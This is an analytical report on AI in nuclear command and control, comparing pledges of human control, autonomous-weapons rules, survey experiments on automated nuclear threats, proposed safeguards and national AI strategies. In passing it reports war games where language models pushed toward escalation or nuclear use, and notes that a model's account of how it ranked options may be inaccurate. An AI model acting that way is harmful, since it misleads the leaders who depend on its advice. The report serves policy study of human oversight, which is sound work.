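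Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation, so that leaders have more time to question a warning. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, argues that the UN route is unpromising because the nuclear powers are rivals and states with and without the weapons are divided. RSIS, a Singapore research school, thinks the resolution at least created a platform for further talks.

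A binding treaty looks unlikely while Russia says nobody knows what the terms mean. Talks on definitions would be a more realistic start, and they would test whether that objection is sincere. No state would have to reveal how its warning system works. The P5 could hold the talks in private, among nuclear-armed states only, as Russia says it prefers.

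## What a promise of human control covers

Governments have described human control of nuclear weapons in three ways. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American, British and French promise covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. China's usual phrase covers "relevant weapon systems". Only the American, British and French wording comes close to requiring that people check a missile warning before it reaches a president, although any of the three might give that impression.

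### The three wordings

The 2024 sentence refers to a single moment, the decision to use the weapons. Raising the alert level, sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons and waking the president are different decisions, although a false alarm could lead to any of them and an adversary might notice. The wording also doesn't clearly cover a failure to respond. If software misclassified a real attack as noise, nobody would be asked to decide whether to respond. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt AI faster.

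The words "informing and executing" extend the promise to the work before and after the decision. The word "critical" weakens it, because no government has published a list of critical actions. The versions also differ slightly. In 2022 the Pentagon referred to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, while the three allies' joint paper refers to decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment", which could include a decision not to use them.

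"Relevant weapon systems" refers to equipment, namely missiles, their launchers and whatever aims and fires them. In one respect this is the broadest wording, because control of a weapon ought to apply all the time, including in storage and on exercises. But nobody can fully keep such a promise for a ballistic missile, because its crew cannot steer it or call it back after launch.

### A warning processed by AI

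Suppose a nuclear-armed state has a command chain like the American one and has added AI wherever it might help. An infrared satellite picks up several bright plumes, and a model classifies them as missile launches. Another program combines this with radar tracks, estimates the targets and gives a 95 per cent probability of attack. The warning centre reports the attack. Planning software compares the attack with existing plans and displays three possible responses. The president picks one, a network carries the coded order, and the missiles launch.

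No government has announced a chain like this, but it makes the differences between the wordings easier to see. The table shows where each one requires a person.

| Step | "The decision" | "Informing and executing" | "Relevant weapon systems" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software classifies the satellite signal | No | Only if the government considers this step critical | No |
| 2. Software combines satellite and radar data | No | Only if the government considers this step critical | No |
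| 3. The warning centre reports an attack | No | Yes, on most readings | No |
| 4. Software proposes responses | No | Yes, on most readings | No |
| 5. The president decides | Yes | Yes | Probably implied |
| 6. A network carries the order | No | Yes, at least to send and confirm it | Unclear; the network may not count as part of the weapon |
| 7. The missiles launch | No | Yes | Yes |

A state could automate six of the seven steps and still comply with the 2024 sentence. A president who had ninety seconds to approve the top item on a machine's list would still be keeping the promise. China has accepted that sentence and also uses its own phrase. Together, its promises require people to make the decision and control the launchers, but not to check the warning.

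Even a "yes" in the table means only that a person takes part. That person might be an officer at the warning centre who can study the raw satellite image, telephone the radar station and report the alarm as false, as Petrov did in 1983, or one who sees only a percentage and two buttons.

### Judgment for conventional weapons

The United States has a looser standard for conventional weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to conduct two extra reviews of some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before the armed forces use them, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

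In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that the drafters of the 2023 version deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He uses "judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who remains accountable for the result.

His simplest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but if too many missiles arrive at once, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode that picks and shoots targets faster than a person could. Nobody approves each shot in that mode, but a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen when to switch it on.

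Horowitz applies the same reasoning to an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after launch, when the pilot can no longer overrule it. A harder case is an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to find enemy bombers and fire on them without further approval. Horowitz thinks the commander still exercises judgment by giving the order, as long as testing has shown that the software can recognise the right aircraft. He is more doubtful about an autonomous tank, because land battlefields are more cluttered and varied.

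Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. It also notes that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which creates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change merely followed the department's style guide. Horowitz is right that "in the loop" poorly describes weapons that navies have used safely for decades. But his alternative depends heavily on the word "appropriate", and the officials who want a weapon may also be the ones who interpret that word.

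Other governments use different terms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain describes its standard as "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context, while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

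Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as an exception. He still finds the phrase "human in the loop" awkward, but thinks it arguably makes sense for nuclear weapons because they are so destructive and because it should be clear that decisions about using them come from the highest level.

Another reason not to apply the standard for conventional weapons to nuclear weapons is that it would permit a machine that retaliates automatically. The standard is reasonable for a ship's gun such as the Phalanx. A sailor who switches a Phalanx to automatic has exercised judgment in advance about targets that have yet to appear. By the same logic, a president who switched on an automatic retaliation machine would also have exercised judgment, and would be accountable for it.

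The conventional standard may change. Trump ordered an update of the directive in June. Officials are also to review key guidance every year to keep pace with the technology, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If they loosen the rule on judgment, the gap between the conventional and nuclear standards will grow.

### Weapons and networks that serve both purposes

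The American distinction assumes that people can tell a conventional system from a nuclear one, but a dual-capable system may differ only in its warhead. An F-35A fighter, for instance, can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. Software that helps its pilot find targets would only need to support "human judgment" on a conventional mission, but on a nuclear mission it might be critical to executing the president's order. The air force could switch some functions off before a nuclear flight, but a foreign radar operator would have no way to know whether it had.

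Shared networks are harder to handle than shared aircraft, because a network can serve conventional and nuclear missions at once. If the armed forces buy AI to interpret early-warning signals for a regional war, the same output could reach the officers who warn the president. The buyers might sincerely consider the purchase conventional.

Directive 3000.09 would not help, because it applies only to weapons. A program that finds targets or ranks options may therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If governments adopted that definition, China's phrase would become much stronger, since "weapon systems" could then include the planning software in the fourth step of the example. A warning program that selects no targets might still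 fall outside the definition.

The simplest solution would be to apply the nuclear standard to anything that feeds into nuclear command, whatever the armed forces bought it for. No government has offered to do this, probably because it would be expensive and would slow the adoption of AI in conventional forces.

### Why critics call the pledge insufficient

Most critics of the pledge want governments to keep it and add to it. They are mainly concerned about the steps before the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (he is not the Patrick Shanahan who approved the 2018 strategy). In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech in Washington, he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up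 their decisions, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons.

The best-known way this could happen is through automation bias, in which people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. In the example, an officer who has seen the warning software be right a thousand times has little reason to doubt the figure of 95 per cent, and rejecting it would mean taking personal responsibility for ignoring an attack. Petrov distrusted a new satellite system, but a successor with a much better system might trust it more and so be less likely to catch its rare mistake.

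Officers who distrust an opaque model could also make the opposite error and reject a correct warning. In both cases, much depends on whether a system's users can exercise appropriate judgment over it, as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues about military AI in general.

Shanahan also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. Automation bias concerns trust in a single answer. But if AI has also written the intelligence summaries, estimated the enemy's intentions and filtered the incoming reports, an officer who wants a second opinion may have to rely mostly on evidence that has passed through similar software.

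A related problem arises when software chooses which options a president sees. A president who picks from three responses on a screen makes a real choice, but the software has already excluded other options, which may have included waiting ten minutes for better radar data. Human planners also limit a president's options, but a president can ask an adviser why one is missing, whereas a language model's explanation may not accurately describe how it produced the list. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Although these were simulations, they are a good reason not to assume that a model's list will be balanced.

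Human control is harder to maintain when events move quickly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions how meaningful that control would be if leaders need AI just to keep up. An enemy could also distort a model's advice by corrupting its training data, and the tampering would be hard to find because the model is opaque.

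Governments have not agreed on what they are promising. In 2023, Saltini found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but it was unclear how similarly they interpreted it. Her finding drew partly on confidential talks among experts, so it is weaker evidence of Russian policy than a public pledge would be.

Nuclear powers cannot verify each other's promises of human control. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from outside whether an officer thought about a warning or just clicked "accept". No nuclear power is likely to show its command software to a rival, and engineers could change the software the day after an inspection.

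Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the pledge itself. According to Su and colleagues, these officials worried in closed meetings that promising human control might legitimise a *human* decision to use nuclear weapons. Their doubts led the United States to drop the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

### The case for a narrow pledge

The narrowness of the 2024 sentence is also its main advantage. A promise that covers more steps requires a government to reveal or give up more, so fewer governments will accept it. China had declined to endorse a text with the longer wording before Xi agreed to the sentence about the decision. Shanahan is concerned about the earlier steps, but he calls that agreement "an important starting point".

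Even Russia might be able to accept a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, told a newspaper that replacing a person in that decision was "currently impractical" and that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention". This is an officer's opinion, not a pledge, and the word "currently" leaves room for change. Still, it suggests that such a promise would require little change from Moscow for now.

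A narrow promise also leaves governments free to use AI where it could make war less likely. A program that compares thousands of past signals might recognise sooner than a tired officer that a warning was caused by sunlight on clouds. Software that cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to two would give the president two more minutes to decide, provided the armed forces didn't respond by setting an earlier deadline.

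The benefit will vary from country to country. AI adds less to a warning system that monitors an adversary with few missiles, because there is less data to sort. Experience also matters. One speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) could imagine AI in nuclear command being destabilising at first and less so once people understood it, though the speaker was not recommending its use there. But armed forces usually learn a technology's limits through accidents, and even one nuclear accident could be unacceptable.

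On balance, the narrow pledge is worth having because it rules out the worst arrangement, in which a machine decides to fire, with almost no downside. It does very little about the more likely danger that a person makes that decision based on a machine's mistake.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

There is also a strategic argument against any pledge, because a state might gain from handing the decision to a machine. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic launch system could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because it would fire even if firing were irrational.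 Political scientists call this strategy "tying hands".

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Horowitz also worked on the Pentagon's directive. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

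In the first study, the automated version included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies to make the test harder.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
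| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out its threat | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

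In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary one. Automation therefore made the threat more effective, but overall support for defying Putin stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending. It did neither, possibly because any nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

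The most important result, and the hardest to interpret, is that the MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat than a non-automated one, though they considered it no more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more cautious. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented.

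The experiments support the theory only in part. The theory depends on automated threats being more credible, but the MPs, who are closest to real decisions, did not find them so. Participants who read the automated version also learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, an adversary would have to wonder whether the machine existed, whether it worked and whether Putin could secretly turn it off, so a threat of machine control is about as hard to verify as a promise of human control.

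Another weakness of the comparison with the game of chicken is that it works only if one side can still back down. If both sides automate, neither can, and a single false alarm could start the war that both systems were meant to prevent.

Some strategists nevertheless want to automate nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz's article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own. They reason that new hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before a president could retaliate. Their worry about time is reasonable, but American missile submarines already make retaliation likely after a surprise attack, without leaving the decision to a computer.

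Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them. They want governments to prepare for adversaries who might build one to coerce others. Their findings are therefore a better argument for persuading Russia to make a pledge than for abandoning an existing one. The findings also suggest why a reckless leader might refuse to make one.

### Making the pledge operational

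The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposes that governments turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards" through security agreements. Governments could start much of this work domestically, without waiting for a treaty.

A fail-safe review is a periodic, comprehensive and independent check of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and to include AI in them. It points out that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that AI may make both assumptions false. It adds that the people who build advanced models rarely understand nuclear operations, and nuclear officers rarely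 understand the models.

In the missile warning case above, a review would establish which steps use software, what each officer can see besides the software's conclusion, and how long the officer has to decide. It would also examine what happens if the software fails or an enemy feeds it false data. The armed forces could include false alarms in exercises and count how often officers overrule the software. If officers almost never do, the human step gives no real control.

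Testing standards could be stricter for nuclear uses than for other military uses. Su and colleagues suggest a scheme like that of the EU AI Act, with more requirements for systems whose failure would be more dangerous. They also want a shutdown mechanism, similar to one that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul for models that pose intolerable risks. But shutting down the AI in a warning system is safe only if officers can still do the work without it, so they would have to keep practising.

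Saltini proposes a moratorium on putting high-risk models into nuclear command, with a scoring system to identify them. Large language models would probably be the first it identified, because they are opaque and sometimes produce false answers that sound certain. For less risky AI, she recommends government talks on human control and unofficial talks among experts on practical ways to guarantee it. A moratorium would be hard to verify, but a state that trusted its own risk scores would still have reason to observe it.

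Coded locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are a useful precedent. They prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes, so the rule on who may use it no longer depends only on obedience. Designers could do something similar for warnings, for example by building the network so that no alarm reaches the president until two officers have separately examined the original sensor data. This would take perhaps a minute out of fewer than ten, and a government would have to decide in advance whether the check is worth the delay.

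## What silence in a strategy shows

An AI strategy might not mention nuclear weapons for at least four reasons. The government may not have been pursuing a nuclear use of AI, or it may have been doing so in secret. The officials who wrote the strategy may have had no authority over nuclear forces, or the government may have covered the subject in another document. Because the omission looks the same in each case, evidence for any of these explanations has to come from other sources.

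### What the strategies name

The table shows how early and recent strategies of six states treat the eight nuclear uses of AI. "Named" means the strategy mentions a use and gives detail, such as a purpose, a risk or a limit. "No detail" means it only mentions the use, a dash means the use is absent, and a question mark means the coding is uncertain. The last column records references to nuclear weapons that do not specify what AI would do.

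| Strategy | Power plants | Misuse by others | Warhead work | Early warning | Planning | Launch | Guidance | Conventional threats | Function not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, defence, 2018 (public summary) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| US, national, 2025 | – | Named | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| US, defence, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| China, national, 2017 | No detail | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
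| China, "AI+", 2025 | ? | ? | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| India, defence task force release, 2018 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | No detail |
| India, defence production report, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russia, national, 2019 | ? | ? | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russia, amendments, 2024 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Britain, national, 2021 | ? | ? | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
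| Britain, defence, 2022 | ? | ? | – | – | No detail | Named | – | ? | No detail |
| France, national, 2018 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| France, defence task force, 2019 | ? | ? | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The dashes for China's 2025 text and the French task force are based on their lists of fields and priorities, so a passing mention elsewhere would change those entries. No strategy in the table clearly mentions warhead work, early warning, missile guidance or conventional threats to nuclear forces. The recent texts are not generally more open than the early ones.

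The British entry for 2022 depends heavily on the coding rules. The defence ministry promised human political control of nuclear weapons. This is a limit on AI rather than a plan to use it, but limits count here, so the table marks "launch" as named. In the same passage, the ministry suggested that AI could help leaders model a crisis but did not mention nuclear plans, so "planning" is marked "no detail". Its phrase "strategic systems" could cover several uses and goes in the last column. If only plans to use AI counted, the "launch" entry would be removed, and Britain would look almost as silent as the United States.

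India's 2018 entry is based only on the word "nuclear" in a list of kinds of warfare. The word could refer to any of the six military uses, but marking all six would count one word as six findings.

A simple word count would have included irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. A search for "nuclear" would have picked up the 2025 American plan for its interest in fission and fusion as energy sources, but missed "strategic systems". A search for "AI" would have missed the main American promise, because the sentence in the 2022 posture review about keeping a human in the loop doesn't mention the technology. India's 2022 report doesn't use the word "nuclear", but it could still be relevant to nuclear forces, since they might share the command and surveillance systems it covers.

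### Testing the four explanations

A strategy may not mention a use of AI because the state was not pursuing it. This explanation would be more convincing if budgets, contracts, tests and testimony also showed no sign of the use, and stronger still if a responsible official explained the restraint. The closest case is American nuclear command around 2019. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the office responsible for carrying out the 2018 strategy, called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause" about bringing in AI. There were also technical reasons for caution. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues judged that machine learning was too unpredictable for nuclear command, and that conventional rule-based software could automate it further instead.

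But restraint in one use of AI does not explain why a strategy omits the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA for the State Department, traces computer support for American nuclear operations back to the late 1950s. A networked system called SAGE combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them, which was artificial intelligence by the standards of the time. The 2018 strategy therefore left out a kind of nuclear use that the United States had practised for about sixty years.

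*The state kept the use secret.* Secrecy could explain any gap, so this explanation needs evidence, such as a classified annex, a withheld report or a budget line without a description. In India, the defence ministry asked a 2018 task force how to make the country a significant AI power in several kinds of warfare, including nuclear. The task force delivered its findings that year, but Boulanin and colleagues note that the ministry never published the full report. A parallel task force under the commerce ministry did publish its own. This shows that the Indian government withheld the answer to its question about nuclear uses, though that answer may have been short or negative.

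The classified parts of the American strategies of 2018 and 2026 are a weaker trace, because nothing public connects them with nuclear forces.

A strategy may omit nuclear weapons because the body that wrote it has no responsibility for them. China's State Council does not command the nuclear forces, and India's Department of Defence Production does not plan for nuclear war, so neither omission is surprising. If this explanation is right, an agency with nuclear responsibilities should write about them when it publishes an AI plan. The American agency that looks after warheads did so in its March 2024 strategy. But the explanation fails for the Pentagon, because it includes Strategic Command, and Hegseth's 2026 orders applied to that command.

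*The government placed the matter in another text.* This explanation is the easiest to check, because a reader can look for the other text and see whether it existed at the right time. The United States published a Nuclear Posture Review in 2018, the same year as the Pentagon's AI strategy. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the review's only direct reference to AI or autonomous systems concerned Russia's underwater drone, Poseidon. Neither document discussed American nuclear AI, and the United States did not promise to keep a human in the loop until four years later.

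The other governments followed a similar order. France joined the nuclear pledge three years after its defence task force reported, and China made its joint statement with the United States seven years after its national plan. India stated its position at the UN in 2025, seven years after its first strategy. Most nuclear commitments now appear outside the AI strategies, but they were published later, so earlier publication elsewhere does not explain why the first strategies omitted them. Some governments may have had unpublished policies. When an American commission recommended a public promise in 2021, it described human authorisation as existing policy.

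Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 is a different case because the posture review and a statute already covered part of the subject. Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon had other priorities. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" there. They saw the department concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it still did some nuclear work, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks.

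That assessment can be true even if AI is "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, as its head said in March. A tool can matter a great deal to one command without being a priority for the whole department.

### Two earlier attempts to look at the systems

Researchers can also look for AI in the weapons and networks themselves, rather than rely on what governments declare. Boulanin and colleagues did this over two years for every nuclear-armed state except Israel, holding workshops and other events in six cities, including Beijing, Colombo and New York. For each state, they made a table of functions such as early warning, command and weapons delivery, with an example of each, its stage of development and what was known about its use of AI.

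Many of the examples are only loosely connected to nuclear weapons. The American table includes Project Maven, which analysed video from counterinsurgency operations, and Perdix, a swarm of about a hundred small drones. It lists machine learning and autonomy only as technologies that "may be used" to guide three hypersonic weapons.

The Chinese table has a more basic problem, because one symbol means "no or unclear". Half of its twelve rows carry that symbol in the column for AI in use, so a reader cannot tell whether AI is known not to be in use or the evidence is unclear. The symbol also appears beside the GJ-11 combat drone and the CJ-10 cruise missile, although the accompanying text lists both among the "most indisputable" Chinese cases.

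McDonnell and colleagues tried to state their uncertainty more precisely. They searched English, Russian and Chinese sources on the United States, Russia and China, and covered eight functions: targeting, planning the use of weapons, surveillance, early warning, missile defence, leaders' decisions, communications and damage assessment. All eight concern the operation of deployed forces, so the study excludes reactors, warhead design and misuse by others.

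The study gives each finding a probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5 per cent) to "almost certainly" (95–99 per cent), and a stage, such as exploring, pursuing or implemented. For example, it rates Russia as "very likely" to have implemented older forms of AI in Perimeter, its reserve system for sending launch orders.

These scales make the judgments easier to compare, but they can also make them look better supported than they are. The study gives a "roughly even chance" that China was pursuing AI for early warning, which mostly means that nobody outside China knows. According to an endnote, the researchers found no evidence of this in credible Chinese sources and inferred it from China's general interest in military AI, its view that its own warning systems were weak, and Chinese articles about American spending.

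The two studies also disagree on this subject. Boulanin and colleagues had listed a Chinese over-the-horizon radar, which can see beyond the curve of the Earth, as an example of AI in early warning, based on an article in a defence magazine. Such surveys differ largely because they accept different sources and define AI more or less broadly. CNA's definition includes any computer that does tasks commonly associated with intelligent beings, so it covers SAGE.

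### SIPRI's survey of February 2026

Saalman limited her survey to China, India and the United States. She used official documents for policy. Governments publish little about weapons and equipment, so for those she used technical, media and industry reports. She chose the systems with the "strongest potential" for AI, so her survey cannot show what share of each arsenal contains AI.

The functions she found for China include missile guidance, situational awareness, simulation, satellite image analysis and drone swarms. Those for India are mainly missile production, image processing, data analysis and surveillance. Those for the United States include diagnostics, maintenance, work on the warhead stockpile, and tests of AI pilots.

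Her wording is most cautious about the systems that would carry nuclear weapons. The table sets out what she reports about the main ones.

| Delivery system | What Saalman reports about AI |
|---|---|
| China: DF-26 missile | Would improve its strikes on moving ships |
| China: DF-27 missile | A "prime candidate" for AI |
| China: H-6N and H-20 bombers | "May have some level" of AI |
| China: JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles | Do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI |
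| India: Agni and Prithvi missiles | AI helps to produce them, according to a laboratory director |
| India: Rafale F3-R aircraft | Has an accelerator that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models |
| India: Mirage 2000 aircraft | May have some, judging by French upgrades to the same aircraft |
| US: Trident II submarine missile | No explicit mention of AI |
| US: Minuteman III missile | Not programmed to learn or adapt |
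| US: B-52H bomber | "Indications" of AI in maintenance, intelligence, decisions and communications |
| US: B-2A bomber | Likely, because it needs similar capabilities to the B-52H |
| US: F-35 aircraft | The programme office chose an AI platform to improve readiness |

Six of the twelve entries say only that AI would help, may be present or is likely to be present. Three report no sign of it. The other three describe specific applications, one in a factory, one for processing images and one for helping to keep aircraft ready to fly. None of the three involves choosing a nuclear target or ordering a launch.

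The survey's summary makes a much firmer claim about AI in Chinese bombers than the evidence supports. It says that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness functions in the H-6N and H-20, while the chapter on systems says that the bombers "may" have some AI.

Some of the evidence on uses outside the delivery systems is better. In 2020, Chinese military units and state space institutes ordered image analysis and data-fusion systems for satellites. A contract is stronger evidence than a technical article about a product's potential because it shows that a buyer agreed to pay for the product, but it does not show that the product works or that nuclear units use it. In the United States, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for work that includes nuclear weapons security.

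Saalman argues that these unofficial sources offer "symmetric transparency", because they contain comparable information about all three countries. They do allow direct comparisons, for instance of Chinese and American image analysis, but they are less comparable in reliability. Some of the Chinese evidence comes from product manuals and company websites, which are written to sell products, while much of the American evidence comes from the armed forces and the laboratories themselves.

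### Has official coverage grown?

In the same survey, Saalman writes that official Chinese, Indian and American coverage of AI in the nuclear field has grown "exponentially" over the past few years. She gives no count of documents, and her account supports the claim for only one of the three countries.

American coverage did expand between 2021 and 2025, but the texts she cites are mainly a commission report, a nuclear posture review, an executive order, a study of weapons of mass destruction, a presidential memorandum and a commander's testimony. The only national AI strategy among them is the plan of July 2025, which treats nuclear weapons as something other people might build with AI. The warhead agency's 2024 document is also an AI strategy, but that agency's whole purpose is nuclear. Almost all of the growth therefore came outside the general AI strategies, and some of it was reversed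 when Trump cancelled the 2024 memorandum in June 2026.

In China, official coverage grew by one important sentence in 2024, but the 2025 white paper returned to general wording. Indian coverage fell from one word in 2018 to none in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage is growing exponentially.

### Does openness reassure rivals?

Boulanin and colleagues suggest disclosure at three levels to keep rivals from assuming the worst about each other's AI. A state could publish a national AI strategy, then its policies on military AI, and then an account of how AI fits into its nuclear modernisation and what limits apply. All six states in the first table have published something at the first or second level, but they have said least at the third.

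But openness can also advertise strength. In his October 2024 speech, General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, presented American "AI superiority" as a way to strengthen deterrence. A Chinese planner could take this as a warning. McDonnell and colleagues expect the United States to use AI partly to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch, for example by finding mobile missiles. More information about such a programme would probably alarm a state that relies on mobile missiles.

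Disclosure can also give a rival something to copy. Boulanin and colleagues list a Chinese command system based on a study of Deep Green, an American research programme to help commanders generate and compare courses of action. More generally, they find that China and Russia use American plans as a benchmark and prioritise the same kinds of capability. The United States has published more than either, so it has probably done the most to inform its rivals and to show them what to build.

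Which effect is stronger depends largely on what a government discloses. A better way to find missiles is threatening news even if the government means to be candid, but a limit on its own systems is not. Cotton's speech included both kinds of disclosure. His statement that AI must never make nuclear decisions was reassuring but general, while his boast about superiority matched what Chinese experts already feared.

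Governments could publish safeguards that are more specific than general principles without revealing much. Boulanin and colleagues propose thorough testing of new AI systems, warning networks that combine different kinds of sensor with different recognition algorithms, and trained people who verify what the networks report. A government could commit to all three without disclosing where its sensors are or how well they work. Its rivals could not check whether it complied, but they would know which steps it considers too dangerous to leave to software.
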